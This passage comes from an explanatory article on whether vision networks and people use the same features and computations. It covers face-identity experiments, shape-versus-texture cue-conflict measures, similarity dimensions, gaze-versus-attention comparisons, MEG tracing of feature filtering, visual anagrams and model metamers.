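Some networks learned the identities without using the face as people do. The University of Glasgow reported that a network that correctly classified 2,000 identities was driven by a heavily caricatured face. Measuring its accuracy alone would not have revealed this. Daube and colleagues suggest that the triplet network and the identity classifier could achieve their goals with a few isolated features, so their training did not push them to represent the rest of the face. The multi-task classifier, which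 had to recover more properties of the picture, came closer to the autoencoders. This fits their explanation, but five networks are too few to establish a rule about training goals.

### Stage four: new views, ages and sexes

So far, all the test faces had been the same kind as those used to fit the weights. For the last stage, the researchers used results from another 12 people at the institute, who identified the colleagues in altered faces.

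The reconstructions showed which parts of each colleague's face the first 14 people had remembered faithfully. These results determined two sets of altered faces, each at five strengths. One set had the colleague's real features in the parts people remembered faithfully and was average elsewhere. The other had the colleague's real features only in the parts people had not remembered well. The program then showed each face in five ways: from the front, turned 30 degrees to either side, aged to 80, and changed to the opposite sex. This made 50 pictures of each colleague.

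The 12 people saw each picture five times, for half a second each time. They had to say which colleague it showed or, in the age and sex conditions, whose parent or sibling it might be. They could also answer "other". Strengthening the features that the first group had remembered made correct identification more likely. This is direct evidence that those features were functional, because changing them changed the answers of people who had not taken part in the first experiment.

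The researchers kept the weights fitted to the forward-facing faces and took the colleague with the highest predicted rating as each network's answer.

| Test | Which model came closest to people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Front view | The view-invariant autoencoder, slightly ahead of the ordinary one |
| Turned 30 degrees either way | The view-invariant autoencoder, clearly ahead of the ordinary one; the pixel analysis did badly |
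| Aged to 80 | The pixel analysis, slightly ahead of the view-invariant autoencoder |
| Opposite sex | The view-invariant autoencoder, ahead of the ordinary one |

The table leaves out the model based on the generator's shape settings. That model did better than both autoencoders on turned faces, but it had an unfair advantage because it received the three-dimensional shape directly instead of inferring it from a picture.

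The autoencoders and the pixel analysis were nearly tied until the turned faces separated them. Without those faces, there would have been little reason to think that matching people's ratings took anything more complicated than a mixture of pixel patterns. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that presents designing or selecting stimuli on which models disagree as a general strategy.

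However, this was a weaker test of generalisation than it seems. The turned views were new to the fitted weights but not to the networks, whose training images had included the four colleagues at the same angles. The view-invariant autoencoder had also been trained to turn a face back to the front. Exposure can't fully explain the result, because the other networks were trained on the same pictures and the pixel patterns also came from nine viewing angles. But the training images included no faces older than 65, and on faces aged 80 the pixel analysis did best by a small margin. The view-invariant autoencoder did best on the opposite-sex versions of the colleagues, which were also new to the networks.

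### What the fitted weights leave open

The experiment provides much better evidence of shared features than a high score on ordinary photographs. It identifies a feature, shape, that accounts for both the human ratings and the network's predictions, trial by trial. But the match is between a person and a network with weights fitted to that person's ratings. Nobody had trained the view-invariant autoencoder to judge likeness, and the researchers' attempt to get predictions from the networks without fitting weights failed.

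As with linear predictivity, the experiment shows only that the autoencoder's embedding contains the shape information people use, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show how the autoencoder uses that information for its own task.

The result is stronger than a typical brain-prediction score for two reasons. The generator set shape and texture separately, so texture could not substitute for shape when the weights were fitted. Some of the five networks also did much worse than others, even though all five were fitted.

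A null result in an ordinary experiment usually leaves the question open, but *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) argues that a failed test in a comparison between people and networks seriously undermines the claim that both rely on the same mechanisms. The triplet network's poor results count against it as a model of how these people remembered faces, though they would be stronger evidence if its embedding had been as large as the others'.

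### Four colleagues in an artificial world

The networks also learned about faces only from the generator's pictures. In these, every difference between two people comes from the shape and texture settings, so an autoencoder has to represent those settings in some form to rebuild the pictures well. This probably favoured the autoencoders. One trained on ordinary photographs would have to use part of its embedding for backgrounds, clothes and hairstyles, and might represent the shape of the face less accurately.

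Hair is a particularly obvious omission because many people would recognise a colleague by it. Daube and colleagues point out that newer generators, trained on large collections of photographs, can produce very realistic faces "complete with hair". But the generators' internal settings are hard to understand and separate, so an experimenter who changes one may change several properties at once. The introduction to *A spatiotemporal style transfer algorithm for dynamic visual stimulus generation* similarly describes computer graphics methods in vision research as often inflexible and unlike the natural visual environment.

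The sample was also small, with four target faces and participants who all worked at the same institute. The finding that texture didn't matter applies to faces of the same sex, age and ethnicity as the colleague; if those traits had varied, skin colour and wrinkles might have mattered a great deal.

The winning network was also the best of only five. Daube and colleagues say its predictions and features still matched people's imperfectly. They note that it lacked many known properties of human vision, such as feedback and repeated glances at different parts of a face.

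### A comparison without fitted weights

In their 2025 study, Strehle and Tong avoided the problem of fitting by directly comparing activations in a network already trained for face recognition. They counted as the network's choice whichever of two alternatives produced activations that correlated more strongly with those for the target face. They used no human data to calculate these choices, so the correlation of 0.51 between human and network preferences for front views cannot come from fitting.

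When the two alternatives were turned 22.5 degrees away from the target's forward-facing position, people's choices favoured shape on 60.1% of trials, down from 70.1%, while the network's figure changed little, from 60.4% to 58.3%. Turning the faces made the overall preference for shape more alike in people and the network, but it did not increase their agreement about particular comparisons, for which the correlation was 0.46. The study adds evidence that a working face-recognition network is sensitive to shape, as people are, but a correlation of about 0.5 leaves most of the variation in people's preferences unexplained.

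Texture seems to have mattered more here than in Glasgow, since people chose against shape on about three in ten front-view trials, although some of those choices may have been guesses. The difference may come from the task, because Strehle and Tong's observers compared faces in front of them, while the Glasgow participants compared faces with a memory of someone they knew.

### Does the answer depend on which pictures you choose?

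In 2023, the neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow raised a more general objection to the 2022 article on degrees of equivalence. He argued that the similarity between two systems depends continuously on the input distribution, meaning which stimuli the experimenter shows and how often. If so, the question of whether a person and a machine "use the same features" may not have a yes-or-no answer.

The freckles example shows the difficulty. One observer judges by shape, using the jaw, and another by texture, using the freckles. If texture always agrees with shape, the observers give identical answers. If it agrees 90% of the time, their answers are fairly similar, and if it agrees half the time, their answers are unrelated. Neither observer changes across these cases, and there is no point at which the two suddenly become different.

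Even when the features vary independently, the result still depends partly on how much the experimenter varies each one. Suppose a person's rating is a shape score plus a texture score, and the two scores vary independently by the same amount. Each then accounts for half of the variance in the ratings. If the experimenter triples the standard deviation of the shape scores, their variance becomes nine times as large, and shape accounts for 90%. The experimenter could report that the person relies equally on both features or almost entirely on shape, even though the person rates the objects in the same way each time. Strehle and Tong's 70.1% also partly reflects how large they made the differences in shape and in texture.

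Schyns, Snoek and Daube (2023) state their position in the title of their reply, *Stimulus models test hypotheses in brains and DNNs*. The 2021 paper explains the reasoning. An experimenter who builds a generator has to say which properties might matter, so the choice of stimuli is itself the hypothesis. The Glasgow generator tests the idea that people represent faces in terms of three-dimensional shape and surface texture, and testing a different idea would require a different generator. Ideally, the generator would be the exact inverse of the brain's processing, which would let researchers control every stage of that processing. Nobody has such a generator, so the practical approach is to build several and compare them.

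This is a good answer on whether a feature matters at all. If a person goes only by the jaw, freckles will carry no information about the person's responses in any experiment that varies the two independently, however often each appears. The answer is less complete on how much a feature matters, because that depends on the range of stimuli. A claim of shared features must list the features that the researchers varied, and Pitkow's point means it should also give the range over which they varied them.

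The Glasgow results illustrate his point. On forward-facing faces, the pixel analysis matched people almost as closely as the autoencoders did, but on turned faces it did not. Anyone who uses such a comparison to judge a machine's reliability needs to know which kind of face the machine will be used on.

To show that people and a machine use the same features, an experiment needs more than simple synthetic pictures or natural ones. According to *Model-optimized stimuli*, a Vision Sciences Society symposium abstract, a model based only on simple synthetic stimuli may fail in natural environments, while correlations between properties make results from natural stimuli hard to interpret. The abstract proposes using models to design complex stimuli that separate those properties.

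## Do vision models recognise objects by the cues people use?

The Glasgow generator could vary shape and texture separately because all faces share one basic layout. Building such a program for cats, bicycles and teapots is much harder, so researchers who study everyday objects often start with photographs and combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

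In a cue-conflict test, each picture contains two cues that point to different answers. The usual example is the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. An observer who answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one who answers "elephant" has followed the texture.

The best-known pictures of this kind date from 2019, when Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software to repaint photographs of some objects with the surface patterns of others. They made 1,280 pictures from 16 categories, which they later used in their largest experiment on error consistency. Researchers use the answers to calculate a shape-bias score:

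shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network sees 100 of these pictures and gives 18 shape answers, 42 texture answers and 40 answers that match neither cue. Its shape bias is 18/(18 + 42), or 30%, because the score excludes the other 40 answers. A person who gives 85 shape answers and 5 texture answers has a shape bias of 94%.

In the original tests, people mostly classified objects by shape and CNNs mostly by texture. This could matter for reliability, because a network that recognises horses by their coats may fail when a horse is wearing a rug.

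Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, had already tried something similar with 40 silhouettes, each filled with another object's texture, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. They showed them to VGG-19, a CNN with 19 layers and a thousand possible labels. Its first choice matched the shape in five pictures, the texture in four and neither in the other 31. The formula counts only the nine matches, so it gives a shape bias of 56%. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that the network assigned to the shape and texture labels in all 40 pictures, shape was ahead in 17 and texture in 23, which gives a shape bias of 43%. Whether the network appears to favour shape or texture therefore depends on which measure is used.

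The result also depended on the kind of object. The shape label was more probable than the texture label for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects, but for only three of the 20 animals. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) similarly reports large differences between objects on the 2019 test. An overall score can hide these differences, and it depends on how researchers average the results. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, takes the median of the scores for each category.

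### Why the score can mislead

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias as one that gives 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise just because a network gets worse at recognising texture. As the researchers reduced the precision of CNNs' stored weights, the networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their shape bias rose.

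The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. When a group of CNNs trained on ImageNet could use all their labels, an average of 4% of their answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. When the researchers restricted the labels, the averages were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with restricted labels.

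Kim and colleagues prefer the full set of labels because it reflects the network's actual output. But people in these experiments choose from a short list, so the short list is better for comparing networks with people.

The pictures are a third problem. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the 2019 pictures, agreement was 0.73 on shapes but only 0.29 on textures. If people can't tell what a texture is, they will mostly have to answer by shape. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore come from unclear textures in the pictures.

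Their replacement test uses 6,000 photographs from 20 categories, which the researchers turned into pictures of a shape alone or a texture alone. A network scores 1 on a picture if it ranks the correct label first, ½ if second, ¼ if fourth and so on. The test averages shape and texture scores separately, so a network can do well or badly on both.

A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. So the best-known difference between CNNs and people, the CNNs' preference for texture, depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

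The new test also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues checked it partly by seeing whether it measured a stronger shape preference in networks trained in ways they expected to increase that preference, and those expectations could be wrong. The shapes and textures also come from different categories, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, so a network might score higher on shape just because it recognises clocks better than strawberries.

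### Preferring a cue and needing it

A network may rely more on one cue but still be able to recognise objects without it. Suppose a network gives an animal 3 points for matching shape and 4 for matching texture, and needs a total above 2 to name the animal in an ordinary picture. On a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" always beats "cat" by 4 to 3, so the network's shape bias is zero. But if an experimenter removes the texture from a picture of a cat, the 3 points for shape are still enough for the network to answer "cat".

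Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn to measure how much networks and people depend on each. They concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape features, and that newer designs and training methods can substantially reduce this dependence. This conflicts with the usual reading of the 2019 test, but the two experiments measure different things, so both sets of measurements could be right.

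The most important cue also varied with the field. Models for ordinary photographs depended most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A hospital therefore can't infer from results on ordinary photographs which cue its own system uses.

Removing a cue cleanly is difficult, however. Kim and colleagues object that Burgert and colleagues did not fully account for fine texture. If some texture remained after suppression, the experiment would underestimate how much the networks rely on it.

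Some researchers have since become more careful about what they claim. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a network that learned partly by imitating another, and whose choices on the cue-conflict test moved close to people's. The paper calls this a shift in preference and, citing Burgert and colleagues, does not claim that the network relies less on texture.

### Shape without the arrangement of parts

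The word "shape" covers both small pieces of contour and the way they fit together. A network that labels an image "cat" whenever the image contains the outline of a pointed ear will have a high shape bias, even if it would give the same label with the ear where the tail should be.

Baker and colleagues tested this difference in their last experiment. When they disrupted an object's overall shape but kept its local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the local contours but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed.

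The 2019 cue-conflict pictures don't separate the two kinds of shape well. Kim and colleagues found that the categories whose shapes networks recognised well in these pictures tended to be those they recognised well from edges, but not those they recognised well from silhouettes. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues found that training methods that raise shape bias do little to make a network more sensitive to how parts are arranged.

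A person and a network that both "use shape" may therefore use different stimulus features. In the 2022 ladder's terms, the list of properties that the experimenter varies should include contours and their arrangement separately.

### Newer networks on the test

Recent results suggest that training with language makes networks rely more on shape, though the evidence is uneven. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks relied mostly on texture and that language guidance during training markedly increased their reliance on shape. The study used its own cue-conflict pictures, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the 2019 set.

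Kim and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a family of networks trained on images with text, and DINOv2, a family trained without labels. Only one of the three OpenCLIP networks had a statistically significant preference for shape on the 2019 pictures, but all three did on the new ones. The three DINOv2 networks preferred shape on both sets. These results don't show whether the preferences are as strong as people's.

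Everyday photographs also contain a background, which silhouettes and patches of texture lack. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) used 600 photographs from ObjectNet, a collection that shows household objects from unusual viewpoints and in unusual surroundings. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose the correct category out of ten 92% of the time. CoCa, a model trained on images and text, did about as well, while all the CNNs did worse.

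In another experiment, isolating the object from its surroundings helped both people and machines. CoCa was the only model to match people's pattern of results across categories. This makes CoCa the most human-like of the tested models in accuracy, but doesn't show which cues it used.

### What makes two objects alike

Shape and texture are visual cues, but people also know what objects are for. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues examined how much this knowledge matters in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2024). They used the same three-picture odd-one-out task as Avitan and Golan, with 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects, and generated 20 million choices from the activations of VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN.

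The researchers then used software to find a short list of numbers for each object that would predict the choices. Each position in the list, called a dimension, stands for a property, and a high number means that the object has a lot of it. The software allowed no negative numbers and favoured lists that were mostly zeros. It started with 150 dimensions and discarded those that mattered for hardly any objects, which left 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16.

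For example, a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine could each be given a number on just two dimensions, "food" and "red". Multiplying two objects' numbers on each dimension and adding the results gives their similarity.

| | Number for food | Number for red | Strawberry and banana | Strawberry and fire engine | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Fire engine |
| Network | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Banana |

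Both of these invented observers register both properties. They choose differently because the person gives more weight to food and the network to colour.

The software doesn't name the network's dimensions, so twelve people looked at pictures with high and moderate values on each one and suggested labels, such as "round" or "food-related". The human dimensions already had labels from earlier research. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, then classed each dimension as visual, semantic (to do with meaning), mixed or unclear. They agreed on 82% of their ratings, and a third person settled the rest.

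Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people. VGG-16 and four other networks had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. CLIP was more visual than people, but less so than the other networks. An analysis based on a language model's representation of meaning gave a similar pattern, so the experts' judgement alone doesn't explain the result.

To find out which dimensions affected the choices, the researchers removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probability of each choice. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, and visual and mixed ones mattered most for VGG-16. In a sizeable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons, which is the situation the Glasgow agenda warns about.

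Even dimensions with the same apparent meaning could differ. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, but it had high values for cages and mesh and very low values for some animals. An experimenter who looked only at its highest-scoring pictures would have missed this.

The comparison is uneven because the people judged similarity, while VGG-16 was trained to name objects. The model's choices were calculated by comparing activations in one layer. People may well use what they know about a fire engine to judge its similarity to other things, but recognise it mainly by how it looks. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that human object recognition may have a similar visual bias. Their study is good evidence that people and these networks organise objects differently, but weaker evidence that they recognise objects by different cues.

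### Telling textures apart

A person and a network could both prefer texture yet represent it differently. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, July 2026) compared people with VGG-19 and the vision transformers CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, the last of which learned to generate images.

They began with 5,640 photographs of textures and used three programs to make a simplified version of each. The crudest versions were patterns of black and white squares. The next were grey and kept some of the original structure, and the most elaborate kept the colours and most of the detail.

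The researchers wanted to know whether a network that treats two photographs as neighbours also treats their simplified versions as neighbours. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour in one set and checked how that neighbour's counterpart ranked in the other set. With *N* images, the measure is

information imbalance = (2/*N*) × average rank

Random ranks average about *N*/2, which gives an imbalance of 1. An imbalance of 0.1 means that the counterparts are, on average, within the closest 5% of images.

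The vision transformers gave values of about 0.1 or less when the researchers compared the photographs with the two richer kinds of synthetic texture. VGG-19 gave values of around 0.9 for every pair, so it kept almost none of the neighbours.

The researchers also showed 51 people three grey textures at a time for 200 milliseconds. Two were of the same kind, such as two photographs, and people had to pick the odd one out. They easily picked out the black and white squares but often confused the other kinds. Their accuracy on each pair of kinds correlated strongly with the results from all three transformers, but not significantly with those from VGG-19.

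This is suggestive, but each correlation rests on only six points, one for each pairing of the four kinds of texture. Half of those pairs include the black and white squares, so a model could score well just by treating the squares as different from everything else. The tasks also differed, since people looked for the odd kind, while for the networks the researchers measured which images stayed neighbours.

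De Paolis and colleagues think architecture may be the main reason for the difference, because a transformer can relate distant patches of an image from the start. However, they tested only one CNN. They also write that all four networks were trained on ImageNet, whereas Kim and colleagues list a different, much larger dataset for DINOv2. The difference could therefore come from the training images.

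### Where people and captioning models look

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, controlled the training better by training four image-captioning models on the same captions. Each model had an encoder, which turns the image into numbers for 196 patches, and a decoder, which writes the caption one word at a time. The models covered all four combinations of two encoders (a CNN and a vision transformer) and two decoders (a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running memory from word to word).

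For each word, the decoder gives every patch an attention weight, which sets how much that patch contributes. The researchers averaged these weights into a map and compared it with the eye movements of 49 people looking at the same 200 photographs. Twenty-two of the people described the scene, and the other 27 said what someone in the picture was paying attention to.

People didn't all look in the same places. The average correlation between two people's maps was 0.272 when they judged someone's attention and 0.248 when they described the scene. The table gives each model's correlation with people as a percentage of those figures. The "corrected" columns remove the effect of the general tendency to look near the centre of a photograph.

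| | Someone's attention | Corrected | Describing the scene | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| CNN with transformer | 74% | 54% | 61% | 48% |
| Vision transformer with LSTM | 81% | 66% | 83% | 63% |
| Vision transformer with transformer | 57% | 52% | 48% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |
| Average gaze on the other photographs | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
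| Outlines of the people in the picture | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |

Molmo and Qwen3.5 are larger multimodal models included for comparison. The last two rows aren't networks. A map of where people had looked in *other* photographs scored higher on scene descriptions than any of the four trained models, so a high uncorrected score may require little understanding of the picture.

The choice of decoder accounted for 43% of the variation in the scores, and the choice of encoder for 9%. Models with LSTM decoders best matched where people looked, but they spread their attention over nearly all 196 patches, whereas people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The transformer decoders were more selective, at 91 to 148 patches, and their attention maps changed more between the two tasks.

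When the researchers used the maps to predict brain activity, the choice of encoder affected the predictions, but the choice of decoder had no overall effect. The brain recordings came from people who kept their eyes on the centre of the picture and did a memory task, so the change of task may explain some of this result.

Looking at something also doesn't necessarily mean using it. People move their eyes partly to find out what is there, while the models receive all 196 patches at once. A large attention weight on a patch doesn't show that changing that patch would change the caption, so these maps can't identify functional features by themselves.

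### Is one architecture more human-like?

Vision transformers did better in the texture study, and CNN encoders did better in the attention study. The tasks are so different that both results could be right. The CNN advantage is also less secure than it appears from the uncorrected scores. After correction for the centre of the picture, the vision transformer did better than the CNN on scene descriptions when both had an LSTM decoder (63% against 54%).

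In the studies of errors, too, neither architecture was closer to people overall, since CNNs were closer under mild distortion and vision transformers under severe distortion. Anyone claiming that one architecture "sees more like people" needs to name the task and the measure, and to compare networks with the same training. The attention study comes closest to such a comparison, but its two types of decoder differed in size and depth.

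The choice of measure probably explains more of the conflict over shape and texture, because it changed the result for the same ResNet-50. It can't explain all the differences between people and networks, because in Baker and colleagues' last experiment, the same change to a picture stopped people from recognising the object but didn't change the networks' answers.

### Multimodal models in use today

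Most of this evidence comes from systems that only label or encode images. A multimodal chat model also reads a question and writes an answer, so the shape bias measured in its answers can depend on the wording of the question as well as on the model. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that prompts could move such models towards shape or texture without much effect on accuracy. Neutral questions often gave results similar to those from questions about shape.

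The chat models in that study, such as LLaVA-NeXT-7B, are now old. There appears to be no published shape-bias score for the leading multimodal chat models of 2026. The attention study covers Qwen3.5 9B, a small model from 2026, but only compares its attention maps with people's gaze. The similarity and texture studies include CLIP, an image encoder of the kind found inside many multimodal models, but they don't test a complete chat model. It is still unknown whether today's largest multimodal systems recognise a horse by its outline, its coat or the field behind it.

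## How could one show that the steps of computation match?

Two systems can respond to the same features but combine them by different rules. Suppose a program generates pictures in which the strength of the evidence for eyes and for a mouth can each be set to 0, 1 or 2. One system adds the two scores and classifies a picture as a face when the total is at least 2. Another does so only when each score is at least 1.

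| Eyes | Mouth | Adding system | Both-parts system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Not a face | Not a face |
| 1 | 0 | Not a face | Not a face |
| 1 | 1 | Face | Face |
| 2 | 0 | Face | Not a face |

If the experimenter uses only scores of 0 and 1, the systems agree on every picture. When the four combinations are equally common, the eyes and the mouth each carry 0.31 bits of information about the answer in both systems. The systems therefore pass the test of shared features, but they disagree on a picture with two very clear eyes and no mouth.

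Even well-chosen pictures can't tell every pair of algorithms apart. A third system that checks the eyes first, and looks for a mouth only if the eyes score at least 1, gives the same answer to every picture as the both-parts system. As with the mane and the long head, a researcher can distinguish these two systems only by following the features inside each one. Researchers have begun to do this in people and in networks, mostly in separate experiments.

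### Following a car through the brain

Duan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), with Schyns as senior researcher, traced features through the brains of ten people in *Pre-frontal cortex guides dimension-reducing transformations in the occipito-ventral pathway for categorization behaviors*. Every picture showed a city street with a face in the middle, a pedestrian on one side and a parked vehicle on the other. In each block of trials, people answered one of four questions about the same pictures: whether the face was happy or neutral, whether it was male or female, whether the pedestrian was male or female, or whether the vehicle was a saloon car or an SUV.

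The researchers used a technique called Bubbles, which shows people a picture only through soft-edged holes in random places. If someone judges the expression correctly more often when the mouth shows through, the mouth is a functional feature for that person and that question. Most of the results were unsurprising, with people using the mouth to judge expression and parts of the body to judge the pedestrian's sex. But they didn't all use the same features. One person recognised the type of vehicle from the windscreen, bonnet and front wing, and another from a wheel and the badge.

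The researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to estimate activity at 5,107 places in the cortex every 1.67 milliseconds. For each place and moment, they calculated the mutual information between signal strength and how much of a feature had been visible. This differs from measuring activity, because a very active place may carry no information about the vehicle. People saw identical pictures in all four tasks, so any difference between tasks in how the brain processed a feature must come from the question.

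The brain activity went through three stages:

| Time after the picture appeared | What the activity carried |
|---|---|
| 50–120 milliseconds | The occipital cortex, at the back of the head, carried features that the task required and features that it didn't |
| 121–150 milliseconds | The occipital cortex lost most of the unneeded features, while the needed ones passed into regions further forward |
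| 161–350 milliseconds | The regions further forward carried mainly the needed features, along with growing information about the category |

The unneeded features got no further than the junction between the occipital and temporal lobes. The exception was the eyes of the central face, which stayed in the signal during both face tasks even though judging the expression didn't require them. At least eight of the ten people showed the three stages.

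The question affected processing before the unneeded features disappeared. In one person, the signal at one place in the occipital cortex 111 milliseconds after the picture appeared depended on how much of the vehicle showed. As more of it showed, the signal changed one way if the question was about the vehicle and the opposite way if it was not.

The researchers attribute this to the pre-frontal cortex, behind the forehead. Their evidence is synergy, the information that two signals give together beyond the sum of what each gives alone. Suppose a strong occipital signal means "vehicle visible" when the pre-frontal signal is high, and "vehicle hidden" when it is low. You would need both signals to know whether the vehicle was visible. When a feature was needed, the researchers found synergy between the visual regions and two lower parts of the pre-frontal cortex, the orbitofrontal and ventromedial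 regions, from 96 to 150 milliseconds. When the same feature was not needed, the synergy was mainly with the orbitofrontal region and came earlier, from 71 to 95 milliseconds.

This is good evidence that pre-frontal activity accompanies a change in how visual regions handle a feature. The word "guides" in the paper's title implies that the pre-frontal cortex causes the change. The evidence doesn't establish that, because synergy has no direction and nobody disrupted the pre-frontal cortex to test whether the filtering would stop.

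Duan and colleagues say that DNNs should replicate these mechanisms. A standard CNN could not do so, even with a separate output for each of the four questions. It would process the picture the same way for every question, so it couldn't discard information about the vehicle for one question and keep it for another. A network would have to receive the question as well as the picture, as multimodal chat models do.

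The experiment shows where and when the brain drops features, but not how it combines the ones it keeps. A person who uses both the wheel and the badge might add up the evidence or require some of each, like the two systems in the face example. The Glasgow group's earlier experiment studied combination more directly, using AND, OR and XOR rules that the experimenters had set.

### A wolf and an elephant from the same pieces

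Researchers can examine a network more thoroughly than a brain, because they can read every activation and switch off any part. Doshi and colleagues used this access to study how networks combine the parts of an object. They made pairs of pictures in which both pictures use the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant.

They made these "visual anagrams" with a diffusion model, a program that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. At every step, the program estimated what noise to remove so that one arrangement of the pieces would show a wolf, and what to remove so that the other would show an elephant. It moved the second estimate's pieces back to their places in the first arrangement and combined the two estimates, so the picture gradually came to fit both descriptions.

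A network gets a point only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly. One that uses the pieces but ignores their arrangement will give both pictures the same label, so it can't score. Guessing among the nine animals in the test would score 1 in 81, or about 1%.

The researchers tested 86 trained networks on 72 pairs. Two vision transformers of the same size had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%), but the first, trained on labelled photographs, scored 24% on the anagrams, and the second, a SigLIP model trained on images with text, scored 78%. ResNet-50 scored 17%, while the best models approached the human score. Most of these had learned from text or, like DINOv2, without labels. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the networks' scores correlated almost perfectly with their first scores (0.99).

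The best networks probably don't rely only on the seams, where neighbouring pieces form a telltale bit of outline. BagNets are CNNs that recognise ordinary photographs fairly well, although each of their units uses only a small patch of the picture. These patches can include a seam, yet the three BagNets scored between 1% and 6% on the images made of pieces.

### Where the network puts the pieces together

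In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2, one block of layers at a time. In one condition, each patch could draw only on patches up to one or two steps away, and in the other, only on patches further away. A puzzle piece is about four patches across, so the first condition largely confined the exchange to a single piece and its edges.

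The anagram score fell sharply when only nearby patches were available, especially when the restriction was in the middle blocks, but barely changed when only distant patches were available. The transformer trained on labelled photographs depended less on distant patches, which fits its low score.

The researchers also compared activations for pairs of pictures that had the same pieces but different animals, different pieces but the same animal, or different pieces and different animals. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained with text, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar activations. Just past the middle of the network, showing the same animal began to make activations more similar, and by the end, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces had the larger effect in every layer.

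*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, examined what the patches exchange. The method splits each activation into an overall average, a part due to position, and a part due to content, meaning whatever is specific to the picture. Suppose a unit's activation averages 5 over all images and patches, but 7 over all images in the top left patch. That position contributes 2. If the unit's activation there is 10 for a particular picture, the content contributes the remaining 3. To check the split, the researchers tried to predict a patch's position from the content part alone, and did no better than chance.

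In DINOv2, the position parts formed a two-dimensional map through all 12 layers, while the content changed steadily. In a transformer trained with labels, the map had shrunk almost to a line by layer 5, and the content in late layers still resembled that in early ones. The paper's interpretation is that the second network only turns an "eye" into a slightly sharper "eye", while DINOv2 places the eye in the context of a face.

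That would explain the anagram scores well, but it rests on comparing two networks that differ in training method and patch size as well as in the state of their maps. *When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract by Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), brings the two lines of evidence together. Its evidence about the exchange between patches is causal, because removing the influence of context in the middle blocks made the anagram score collapse, but its evidence about the map is correlational.

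Other work provides some causal evidence about position. In the original anagram study, versions of the label-trained transformer scored about 50% instead of 24% when they used rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance and direction between patches. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that interfering with position signals inside transformers reduced their accuracy on ImageNet more than comparable interference elsewhere. It also reports that when the researchers withheld rotary encoding from the early blocks and then restored it, later blocks rebuilt much of the lost layout. So a network of that type doesn't need an intact map at every layer.

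This work gives a rough sequence of steps for some transformers, which process the pieces, relate distant pieces to one another in the middle layers, and then name the whole. People can solve the anagrams too, but that doesn't show they take the same steps. In the study, people saw each picture for 750 milliseconds and clicked on one of nine icons. This measured their answers and response times, but not what their brains did to reach those answers.

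### Pictures that only the network recognises

One way to compare intermediate steps without recording from a brain is to identify what information each step discards. In the study of colour, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to the stages of a network. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a particular photograph at a chosen stage.

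In the face example, the first step of the adding system outputs only the total. The pictures (1,1) and (2,0) both produce a 2, so they are metamers for that step, and no later step can distinguish them. The both-parts system keeps the two scores separate, so the two pictures are not metamers for its first step.

To make a metamer of a photograph, the researchers recorded the network's activations, *A*, at the chosen stage. They then started with an image of random noise and calculated how far its activations, *A*′, were from the photograph's:

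mismatch = ‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖

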